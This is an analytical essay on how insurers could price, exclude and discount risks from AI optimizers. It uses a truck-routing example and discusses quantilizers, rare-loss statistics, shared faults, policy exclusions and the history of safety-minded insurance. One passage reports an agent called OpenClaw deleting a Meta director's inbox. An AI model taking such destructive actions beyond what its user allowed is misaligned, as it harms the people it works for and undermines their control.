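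A similar condition could hurt the trucking company, because its insurer pays for crashes but not for late deliveries. A rule that minimizes the insurer's worst losses may require more caution than the losses justify. For firms in this position, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest letting the premium vary with the threshold. The trucking insurer could charge $2.8 million with no extra cap on hours, $2.6 million with a cap one hour below the legal limit and $2.5 million with a cap two hours below. The company would cut the first hour if doing so cost less than $200,000 a year, and the second if that cost less than another $100,000.

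The results also show that the premium saving alone would cover the cost of having a radiologist check about a third of the screening examinations and just under half of those at the clinic. If the firm also counted its retained losses and the cost of its capital, checking every examination would be worth the expense. A firm that considers only its premium saving may therefore not be cautious enough.

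Some of the benefits would not carry over to trucking. Firms that already used the best threshold gained the equivalent of 7% to 8% of their worst-case losses by buying insurance, but only because Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assumed that insurance reduces the capital a firm must hold. They borrowed that assumption from banking rules, and no such rule applies to a trucking company. A router is also harder to audit than a threshold, which is a single number that an auditor can check in seconds. The router has dozens of limits, a map and an objective, and changing any of them can change the risk.

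### When a claim arrives

After a crash, a claims adjuster has to establish what the router did, why, and whether the policy covers the result. Without records of how the software ran, the adjuster has little more than the company's own account. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers require records of each software version and of its inputs and outputs, so that the adjuster can compare the company's promises with its conduct.

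Many agents leave poor records. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and how hard it was to work out what the agent had done and why. Li thinks poor records and behaviour that varies between runs are enough to make agents difficult to underwrite.

An ordinary router is easier to check, because an expert can rerun it with the same orders and software. A quantilizer is designed to choose partly at random, so to reproduce its choice of the school street, the adjuster would also need the random number it drew that morning. Even then, the adjuster couldn't tell from one choice whether the program was drawing at random from the best tenth of the dispatchers' plans or always taking the cheapest. The adjuster would need to see many days of choices, along with the plans it passed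 over. A company that wants a discount for a quantilizer should expect to keep these records from the start.

Such records can also give the insurer grounds to refuse the claim. A company that expects this may log less, as it might if it feared a lawsuit. An insurer could reduce the problem by promising in the policy to refuse claims only for breaches that contributed to the crash.

### Rating the strength of the optimization

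None of these proposals bases the price on how strongly a system optimizes. The questions in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cover how autonomous a system is and how open-ended its task is, and Xu and colleagues rate its actions. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists seven sources of liability when firms let algorithms make operating decisions. These include bad data, poor calibration and models that go out of date, but not how hard the algorithm searches.

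Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki come closest to this idea in a remark about future research. Pricing algorithms at competing firms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement, which exposes the firms to antitrust claims. An insurer could cover those claims and set the algorithm's exploration rate, which is how often it tries something other than the best action it knows. They leave open whether such cover would be desirable, since it might weaken how well antitrust law deters firms. The exploration rate governs how an algorithm learns, which is different from how hard a finished routing system searches for the cheapest plan.

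The number of plans a router compares helps an insurer judge risk only when considered together with what the router's objective leaves out, and neither the company nor the insurer has a complete list of those omissions. The learning controller in the cooling-plant trials compared about 100,000 actions at a time and still kept within its limits about as reliably as the ordinary controller. A router that compares 1,000 plans with no limits could be much more dangerous.

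A quantilizer's $q$ avoids this difficulty because its bound on expected harm also covers harms that nobody has listed. For the dispatchers in the earlier example, an insurer could take $2 million a year as the ceiling on expected harm at $q = 0.1$ and $400,000 at $q = 0.5$. The insurer could write $q$ into the policy, as Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki do with a threshold.

After three years without a serious crash, the strong optimizer may have a better record than the dispatchers, even though it has no ceiling. An insurer that priced by the ceiling would charge more for the quantilizer than a rival that priced by the record, and would lose the customer. The company has a better chance of getting a discount for banning heavy trucks from school streets than for using a quantilizer, because an underwriter can test the ban in an afternoon.

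## Why rare harms from optimizers are hard to price

An underwriter can test a ban in an afternoon, but finding out how often a router will cause a $50 million crash takes far longer. Insurers usually estimate such a rate by counting past losses, which they can't do for a company that has never had one.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, the rule of three. After $N$ trials without a loss, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a loss on each trial is no more than about $3/N$. If the true chance is $p$, the probability of getting through all $N$ trials without a loss is

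$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. Any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20.

Suppose the trucking company's dispatchers route 400 trucks a day, 250 days a year, which makes 100,000 decisions a year. After three years and 300,000 decisions without a catastrophic crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 1 in 100,000 decisions, or one crash a year. If each crash costs $50 million, the company's expected loss could still be as high as $50 million a year.

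If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ replaces the dispatchers, then under the bound derived earlier it could cause up to ten times their harm, so the ceiling rises to $500 million a year. Bringing it back to $50 million would take 3 million loss-free decisions by the dispatchers, or 30 years of them, but only three years of running the quantilizer itself without a crash. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most useful at the start, before the system has its own record.

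An insurer would base its price on a single estimate of the crash rate rather than on the ceiling. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to get such an estimate from a clean record, gives $1/(N+2)$, or about 1 in 300,000. At that rate, expected losses are still $17 million a year, about six times the whole premium in the earlier pricing example. Underwriters know from decades of claims that crashes this expensive are much rarer. But those claims come mostly from fleets that people routed, and the underwriter has to decide how far they still apply once an optimizer does the routing.

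Clean records alone would have to cover 30 million decisions to show that the expected loss is below $500,000 a year. One company would take 300 years to make that many decisions, and 100 similar companies would take three. Pooling their records makes sense only if the companies use much the same router, but then one fault could affect all of them.

### Errors that the optimizer selects

The rule of three assumes that future decisions will be like past ones. That is roughly true of dispatchers who do the same job every year, but much less true of an optimizer.

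Suppose the router includes a model that estimates how dangerous each plan is. Engineers test it on randomly chosen plans and find that it badly underrates the danger of 1 in 1,000. A dispatcher who picked plans at random would use a misjudged one on one day in 1,000. But the misjudged plans may also be the cheapest, because the router doesn't slow those trucks down or send them the long way round. If they are, a router that compares 1,000 plans a day will choose a misjudged one whenever there is at least one among them, which happens on about 63% of days.

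The example is extreme because it makes every misjudged plan cheaper than every sound one. If error and cost were less closely linked, the rate would be lower but still above 0.1%. Engineers can get a more representative figure by testing only the plans that the router picks, but they would need another way to recognize a dangerous plan, since the model has already misjudged it.

A strong router will also send trucks along roads and at hours that no dispatcher ever tried, where the 300,000 clean decisions are no guide. In the energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, a very capable agent could cause a blackout, though one that acted at random would do little harm. An insurer should likewise be wary of a clean record from last year's router, which may have been safe only because it was weaker.

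Updates also reduce how much of the router's record an insurer can rely on. If the supplier updates the router every month, each version makes about 8,300 decisions. An insurer that counted only the current version's record could not put the upper limit on the rate of catastrophic crashes below about 1 in 2,800 decisions, or 36 a year. That is too strict, because most of the software stays the same. But if the insurer instead halves the weight of the old record at each update, the record never counts for more than about 16,700 decisions, even after 20 years without a crash.

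*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts the same difficulty with AI agents. The length of the tasks they can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so the paper predicts that claims data will become less useful within months and that pricing models will lag behind.

### Proofs in place of data

A verified system has an advantage here because engineers can rerun a proof after each update, perhaps overnight, while a loss record takes years to rebuild. A proof also covers every plan in its model, however hard the router searches. But if the model is wrong about certain roads, a strong optimizer will tend to pick those roads whenever the mistake makes them look better than they are.

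A proof lowers the upper limit only on harms its specification covers. Suppose it rules out crashes caused by overlong shifts. For every other kind of catastrophic crash, the company still has only 300,000 clean decisions, so the upper limit is still 1 in 100,000 and $50 million a year. An underwriter can reasonably lower the price if overlong shifts used to cause a large share of serious crashes, but has to get that share from accident statistics because the proof doesn't contain it.

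A proof can replace a question about rare crashes with questions about common events. If the proof assumes that a loaded truck can stop within a certain distance on a dry road, the company can check this against every hard stop its trucks make. After 30,000 stops without an exception, the upper limit on the exception rate is 1 in 10,000, and a large fleet could record that many stops in weeks. The company has no similar way to check the specification, because it can't count violations of a rule that nobody has written. With a verified router, an underwriter can measure much of the uncertainty about the model but has to judge the specification largely by who wrote it and whom they asked.

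### Equal expected losses, unequal premiums

An insurer cannot set a premium from the expected loss alone, even if it can estimate that loss reliably. It must also hold capital to pay claims in a bad year, and rules in Europe and elsewhere typically require enough to cover a once-in-200-years loss. Investors expect a return on that capital, so the insurer adds a capital loading to the premium to fund it.

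The table compares two portfolios of 1,000 policyholders, where each policyholder has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. In the first portfolio, the losses are independent. In the second, all the policyholders use the same optimizer, and a single fault would hit everyone at once. Capital costs 6% a year, as in the earlier pricing formula.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
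| Expected yearly loss | $10m | $10m |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19m | $1,000m |
| Capital above expected loss | $9m | $990m |
| Yearly cost of capital | $0.5m | $59m |
| Premium per policyholder, before expenses | $10,500 | $69,400 |

Few firms would pay $69,400 to insure an expected loss of $10,000, and the insurer can't lower that price by selling more policies. Doubling the first portfolio reduces the capital needed per policyholder from $9,000 to $6,000, because good and bad luck average out more, but doubling the second leaves it at $990,000.

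The 1-in-200 standard can also miss a shared fault. If the fault had a yearly chance of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would fall below the standard's 0.5% threshold, and the insurer could comply without holding any capital against it. The cover would be cheap, but the insurer would probably go bankrupt if the fault occurred and leave the claims unpaid.

Even losses with unrelated causes can be expensive to insure if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to limit the worst ones. Each new policy may then expose the insurer to more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

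### One fault, many policyholders

The second portfolio is an extreme case of accumulation risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and estimates put American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists several ways AI could cause something similar. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. A court ruling could also expand liability for every developer or user at once. Agents can also set off chain reactions among themselves, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes.

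Routers pose similar risks. Many fleets may buy the same map, so one missing bridge height would endanger all their trucks. If several fleets' routers avoid a closed motorway by sending trucks down the same village street, they create a hazard that none would have created alone. An insurer that assesses each fleet separately could miss both problems.

A quantilizer could help with some shared faults. Suppose a bad map update makes one deadly shortcut look like the cheapest plan for 1,000 fleets on the same morning. Full optimizers would send all 1,000 fleets down it. If each fleet's dispatchers would choose that plan on one day in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. On average, no more than one fleet would take the shortcut that day, and the supplier would have a chance to correct the map. The benefit could be large because it reduces the capital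 an insurer needs, which accounted for most of the premium in the second portfolio. A quantilizer would not help with faults that affect every plan, such as a wrong height for the trucks.

Opinions differ on how serious accumulation risk already is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rates it as low or manageable for now but predicts that it will grow quickly. Most developers keep a backup from another model provider, and frequent updates can remove a fault before it leads to years of claims like those over toxic chemicals. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the risk as more serious and argues that no insurer has yet priced it credibly. Insurers mostly reduce their exposure through exclusions and low coverage limits.

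### What insurers charge for doubt

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of the probability, even if their best estimate stays the same. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), professional actuaries advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty covering a $100 repair on each of 100,000 computers. Each actuary set prices for a case where experts agreed on the probability of a fault and for one where they disagreed widely around the same best estimate.

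Actuaries priced the risk of a computer fault with a 1% chance of occurring and an expected cost of $1 per computer. When faults were independent, the median price was $1.05 if the probability was agreed and $2 if it was disputed. When a fault would affect either every computer or none, the median prices were $1.22 and $11.11. Combining a disputed probability with a fault that would affect every computer therefore raised the price to about 11 times the expected cost, far more than either did alone. Between 14 and 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

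A strong optimizer that many firms use combines the same two features. The effect was also greatest for rare events. For shared faults, a disputed probability raised the price tenfold when the chance was 0.1% but only doubled it when the chance was 10%. Hogarth and Kunreuther had already found in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989) that aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely.

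Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report a similar survey of underwriters. One scenario was a leaking underground storage tank, with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or an expected loss of $10,000. The average premium was $17,500 when the experts agreed on both the chance and the size of the loss, $27,000 when they disputed the chance, and $32,300 when the size was uncertain too.

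Removing the doubt would have cut that last premium by 46% without making the tank less likely to leak, a larger discount than the 40% that nuclear insurers have offered for good engineering. A firm might therefore earn a larger discount by making its router predictable than by making it somewhat safer, which favours fixed limits and verified systems over a strong search with a good record. But the survey is weak evidence for the size of such a discount, because only about a fifth of the underwriters replied, and they were pricing hypothetical tanks more than 30 years ago.

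Some of the extra charge may come from how insurers divide up the work. One actuary in the surveys multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 as a "confidence factor" when the probability was in dispute. An underwriter who doesn't know this may add another margin, and so may a reinsurer, which insures the insurer. Three successive margins of 25% would nearly double the price. But an insurer can have sound reasons to charge more when the probability is uncertain. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a theoretical paper, models an insurer that must keep its estimated chance of ruin low, and finds that a more ambiguous portfolio generally requires at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one.

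At some point insurers stop raising the price and refuse coverage. Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers, who said they would probably insure an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good their information was. An objective that leaves out an unknown harm creates that kind of doubt, and if reinsurers decline, ordinary insurers are likely to withdraw too.

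For the storage tanks, Kunreuther and colleagues recommended inspections. The AI equivalent is testing, but insurers don't yet know how to turn test results into a price. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that he has seen no public demonstration of how an AI test score translates into the frequency of losses, and then into their cost. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current evaluations "were not designed for underwriting". Proeve adds that an insurer may prefer not to look too closely, because a client could sue it for finding a weakness and doing nothing about it.

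### The nine Berliner criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner published a checklist of nine criteria that insurers have used to judge whether they can insure a new kind of risk. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI. The table applies them to a strong router.

| Criterion | What insurers need | A strong router |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Doubtful, since the search favours plans with hidden errors |
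| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive it | Manageable for one crash, perhaps not for a shared fault |
| Average loss | Moderate | Moderate for most crashes |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Good for minor crashes, poor for catastrophic ones |
| Information asymmetry | The buyer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Poor unless the insurer can see settings and updates |
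| Adequate premium | It covers the losses and buyers can afford it | Depends on how much capital shared faults require |
| Coverage limits | High enough for the buyer | Probably too low for the worst crashes |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Little difficulty |
| Legal permissibility | The law is clear and allows the cover | Allowed, but the law on software is changing |

For generative AI, the Geneva Association rates maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. (CSIS's summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.) The association calls its ratings subjective, but its survey of 600 businesses offers some support for the one on information asymmetry. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance than others, which is consistent with the early stages of adverse selection.

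The Geneva Association considers traditional AI, which does narrow tasks such as prediction and classification, relatively insurable, partly because its losses are more random and predictable. An ordinary router is closer to this group than to a chatbot, and insurers can base a price on many past truck claims. But even in a narrow task, errors aren't random if the system searches hard enough to find them. So a router that compares 100,000 plans may not belong with traditional AI, even though one that compares a few sensible plans does.

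### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the best public attempt at estimating a loss rate for advanced AI. It combines public incident reports, lawsuits and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index, and measures of use such as active users and business spending into a usage index. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index nearly quadrupled, while the usage index rose to 19 times its starting level. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

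The direction of that trend is more reliable than its size. Leaving out any one source still gives a fall of 69% to 89%. Leaving out both the public incident reports and the lawsuits reverses the trend, but mainly because the remaining data barely cover 2023. A more serious problem is that the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that the companies stopped and undecided lawsuits. Most of the usage figures come from consumers, and the lawsuits exclude traditional AI such as driverless cars and hiring software. Businesses also have good reason not to disclose their failures.

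A lower incident rate per use doesn't necessarily mean fewer claims per customer. If a firm's use of AI grew as fast as the usage index, the firm would have almost four times as many incidents as before. An insurer that based the premium on the firm's revenue would lose money even though the technology had become more reliable.

Over roughly the same period, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects that each could settle for millions or tens of millions. These few prominent cases are weak evidence, and most of the figures are claims that no court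 has accepted. The largest loss also tends to rise with the number of incidents even if the typical incident gets no worse, just as the tallest of 400 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100.

If both trends are real, the premium could rise even though the expected loss stays the same. Suppose that in the portfolio of independent losses, the chance of a loss falls from 1% to 0.2%, while its size rises from $1 million to $5 million. The expected loss stays at $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $19 million to $30 million, so the capital the insurer needs above the expected loss rises from $9 million to $20 million.

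These figures come mostly from chatbots, so they are weak evidence about routers. A truck insurer could do better by comparing crashes per million miles before and after its customers adopt an optimizer. Minor crashes are common enough to show a difference within a year or two. But to use that difference to price catastrophic crashes, the insurer would have to assume that they rise and fall with minor ones. That assumption may fail if a customer has added minor claims to the router's score to keep its premium down.

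## What AI insurance covers, excludes and discounts today

Insurers can stop covering a risk they can't price, and many American insurers spent 2026 getting permission to do that with AI. Most business policies don't mention AI, but one that covers injuries in general probably also covers an injury that AI helped to cause. Insurers call this silent cover. An exclusion removes it. With affirmative cover, the insurer explicitly agrees to cover AI losses and sets a price for doing so.

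*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute. They read insurers' filings with state regulators and concluded that the largest group is silent on AI losses. A policyholder with such an insurer may be paid, but there is a good chance of a dispute. The silence also means that the trucking company's insurer has probably never asked which router the company uses, so a cautious router earns no discount.

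### The standard exclusion

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes a general liability policy's coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The form, reprinted by PropertyCasualty360 (2025), defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can "create content or responses".

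It is unclear whether this definition would include a router that produces no text or images. A conventional router, which searches for plans using rules that engineers wrote, isn't trained on data and so falls outside it. The learning controllers in the cooling-plant trials were trained on data, so whether they fall within it depends on whether a temperature setting counts as content or a response. The form lists text, images, audio, video and code but states that the list is not complete. An insurer could argue that a controller's settings are responses to its sensors.

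The policyholder could reply that choosing a setting is very different from anything on that list, and American courts usually read an unclear exclusion against the insurer. The form's history also supports the policyholder. Verisk's Joseph Lam told Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, that businesses had used AI for decades and that Verisk's customers were worried about the unique risks of generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the agents' association Big "I", similarly distinguishes AI that makes decisions from AI that creates content. The policyholder seems to have the better argument, but Carrier Management (2026) reported that no leading court case had tested the exclusions as of July.

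The words "arising out of" are more dangerous. For instance, language models wrote FM Logistic's warehouse program. If a program like that sent a forklift into a visitor, an insurer could say the injury arose out of generative AI, even though none was running in the warehouse. In *What construction companies should know*, the broker Gallagher warns builders that generative AI anywhere in the chain of causes may be enough for an insurer to challenge a claim, and lists schedule optimization among the AI tools they already use.

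None of this wording depends on how cautious a system is. If anything, the exclusion is more likely to apply to a quantilizer than to a program that searches by brute force for the cheapest plan, because the quantilizer has to be trained on past plans to learn what the dispatchers would do, and the brute-force program isn't trained on data.

CG 40 47 probably wouldn't affect the cyclist's claim, because a separate vehicle policy, not general liability, normally covers truck crashes. But many firms also buy an umbrella policy, which pays once the limits of their other policies run out. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and similar policies, according to Insuraviews data in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. If the trucking company had an umbrella policy above its $5 million vehicle policy, an exclusion in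 the umbrella could leave the company to pay the last $2 million of a $7 million crash.

### Exclusions that would catch a router

Some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Its definition of AI resembles the OECD's and covers machines that infer from their input how to generate an output. Gale thinks even a statistical model might qualify, in which case a learned router certainly would. Another insurer's definition expressly includes systems that produce predictions or decisions, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. Frederick Mutual's definition is circular, since it defines AI as anything that uses artificial intelligence.

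Berkley wrote its best-known AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes, where a truck crash would rarely lead to a claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists a separate Berkley exclusion for general liability. A firm that finds such a clause in its renewal can try to negotiate. The law firm Haynes Boone, which quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, reminds policyholders that insurers may be willing to do so.

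### How many insurers have acted

CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, which came from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers (named in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). Insuraviews looked at filings from January to late April and found that regulators had approved about 41% and rejected less than 1%. The two reports are compatible if most of the other filings in Insuraviews' sample were still pending. Regulators had approved more than 97% of the filings in that sample that they had decided.

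Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that a review by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. An insurer that files one form in 20 states can produce 20 records, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of insurers, and a worse one to the number of policies. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG obtained approval and said it had no plans to use it, and Lam said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting ISO's forms.

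Brokers also object to broad AI exclusions. The chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, said in October that such an exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

An exclusion can still make a firm more careful. If the trucking company had to bear all $7 million of the crash instead of $2 million, preventing the crash would be worth three and a half times as much to it, as long as it had that much to lose. But a small carrier might go bankrupt and leave the cyclist unpaid.

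Insuraviews expects insurers to start offering a second kind of exclusion that restores cover for AI the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit. That would reward caution more directly, since a router with fixed limits and good logs could qualify for cover, while an opaque one could not.

### Policies that name AI

The market for insurance that explicitly covers AI is small, and its policies pay for quite different things. Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, covers what an AI supplier owes its customers if the AI performs worse than the supplier promised. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re itself evaluated before insuring.

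Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, begins by assessing the model. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that its cover would pay if the AI performed worse than initially expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents and ties the cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

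Testudo takes nearly the opposite approach and requires no lengthy audit. It insures firms that use generative AI bought from a vendor, and pays when the AI's output causes other people financial loss, injury, property damage or certain other harms. It doesn't insure firms that sell generative AI or build their own system on a foundation model. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines in June 2026.

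CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. PYMNTS reports limits as low as $2 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Even a $50 million policy would cover a ninth of the $450 million disaster in the break-even example.

The payment trigger is a larger problem for the trucking company. When its router sends a truck past the school because the street is a shortcut, the router has found the cheapest plan, as promised, and its accuracy hasn't fallen. A guarantee of low cost or punctual delivery would not pay for the crash, and it would give the supplier a reason to make the router search harder for cheap or fast routes. A guarantee that rewarded caution would have to specify something like "no heavy truck on a closed street", which Munich Re's structure could probably accommodate.

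Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers took a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and claimed to cover the threat in 53% of those. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit because they relied largely on what insurers advertise. The threats with the most advertised cover include copyright infringement, invented facts and leaked data, which matter much more to a firm that runs a chatbot than to one that operates trucks.

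The trucking company may also have less need for such a policy. In October 2025 the Geneva Association published a table that compared 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of business insurance and listed 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Injury and physical damage caused by AI defects were among the few risks still covered, under general and product liability policies. CG 40 47 took effect three months later and could narrow that coverage.

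### Lawsuits and incidents so far

In one database examined in the RAND study, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models improperly. In another, 599 of 713 public incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Firms that only use AI "barely register in the data yet", according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026).

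For a firm choosing routing software, these counts are weak evidence of safety. Both cover only generative AI, so neither would include a crash caused by a conventional optimizer. The software's role would also be hard to find in other records. A police report on the cyclist's accident would describe the truck, the driver and the road, but probably not the software that chose the street, and the insurer would record an ordinary truck claim. Allianz Commercial, an insurer, thinks reported losses understate the true risk and expects AI claims to rise sharply (Gibson (2026), in *Reported AI losses understate true risk*).

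The figures help explain what insurers have chosen to sell. Insurers can already see losses from copyright claims and deepfakes, and they offer cover for both. These databases contain almost nothing that an underwriter could use to justify a discount for a safer scheduler.

### Evidence from vehicle insurance

Car insurers have much better data, because they already count claims per mile. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo, compares liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline. The baseline draws on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles and is adjusted for where Waymo operates.

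Human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over those 25 million miles. Waymo had nine and two, or 88% and 92% fewer. With only two injury claims, the 92% figure is uncertain, but the low end of its 95% confidence interval is still a 72% reduction. Compared with human drivers in recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo had an interest in the result. The distance is also too short to compare deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per death.

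A truck insurer could use the same design to compare a cautious router with a strong one, but it would need far more miles to detect a smaller difference. The company in the earlier pricing example has one claim every 2 million miles. Its insurer would need about 1.6 billion miles of driving, enough to expect nearly 800 claims, to distinguish a 10% reduction from luck. The company would take 80 years to drive that far, and 80 companies like it would take one year.

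In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its rate by about half for each mile a Tesla drives with its Full Self-Driving software on, beginning in Arizona and Oregon. Lemonade uses data from the car to identify those miles. A customer who uses the software for 60% of their driving would save about 30% on the part of the premium that depends on mileage.

Lemonade bases this discount on what a system does on the road, which it can check without an audit. But the discount rewards people for letting the software drive, and doesn't require the software to be more cautious. Drivers may also use the software mostly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer accidents anyway.

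### No published discount for caution

For AI in other business operations, good governance mostly helps a firm get cover. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Gallagher tells construction companies that clear rules on AI use can reduce both their risk and the uncertainty over a claim. Neither offers a stated percentage discount on the premium.

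A filed discount would be stronger evidence than such advice, because an insurer has to apply its filed rates to every customer who qualifies. But when RAND looked, no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, the part of the American market where state regulators review policy forms and often rates. Specialist AI insurers mostly sell outside it. They may well quote a lower price to a customer whose system performs well in tests, but another firm deciding whether to buy a cautious system can't look up that price.

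No insurer appears to have published a discount for mild optimization or formal verification. None of the 26 products and exclusions that Leung and colleagues list mentions either. The AIUC-1 audit comes closest because it examines the system itself, but the audited firm gets cover in return, with no advertised discount.

The trucking company's best chance of a discount today is through its ordinary vehicle policy. Some truck insurers, such as Progressive with its Smart Haul programme, offer lower premiums to carriers that share their trucks' electronic log data. If a cautious router leads to shorter shifts and gentler driving, the company might earn part of that discount even if the insurer didn't know about the new software.

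## Industries where insurers made operations safer

Insurers in other industries inspected machines, rewarded safer equipment and turned away dangerous customers long before AI insurance existed. It is hard to tell how many accidents they prevented, because insurers prefer safe firms, which would have had fewer accidents anyway. A few studies account for this by using a comparison group. The older cases lack one, but they show what an insurer needs to be able to observe.

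### Inspections, labels and pooled claims

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. Its inspectors looked for corroded plates, cracks and stuck safety valves, and they could limit the pressure at which a boiler ran. A factory owner had to stop the boiler for the inspection, pay for repairs and perhaps accept less steam. The pressure limit resembled mild optimization, because the owner gave up some output every day to avoid a rare explosion.

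Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the insurer, because steel also improved, states passed boiler laws and engineers agreed on a common design code.

Fire insurers were slower to reward safety. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile mill owner in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. The insurer refused, and he and other mill owners then founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The factory mutuals that followed inspected their members' mills and later pressed members to install automatic sprinklers. Sprinklers were expensive but did not slow the looms. Members had few fires, partly because the mutuals admitted only well-protected mills.

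An inspector could not judge the electrical hazard of a lamp or switch just by looking at it. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with this, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts. The manufacturer pays the laboratory to test a design, and an underwriter then only has to look for the label. A similar label would suit small carriers, though a router changes much more after its test than a lamp does. Local electrical codes spread in the same period, so it is again hard to isolate the label's effect.

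Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants and have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their reports. Operators spend staff time on the inspections and make the repairs the engineers ask for. There is much better evidence for the discounts than for their effect on safety, because a government regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down, and serious accidents are too rare to compare well-rated plants with badly rated ones.

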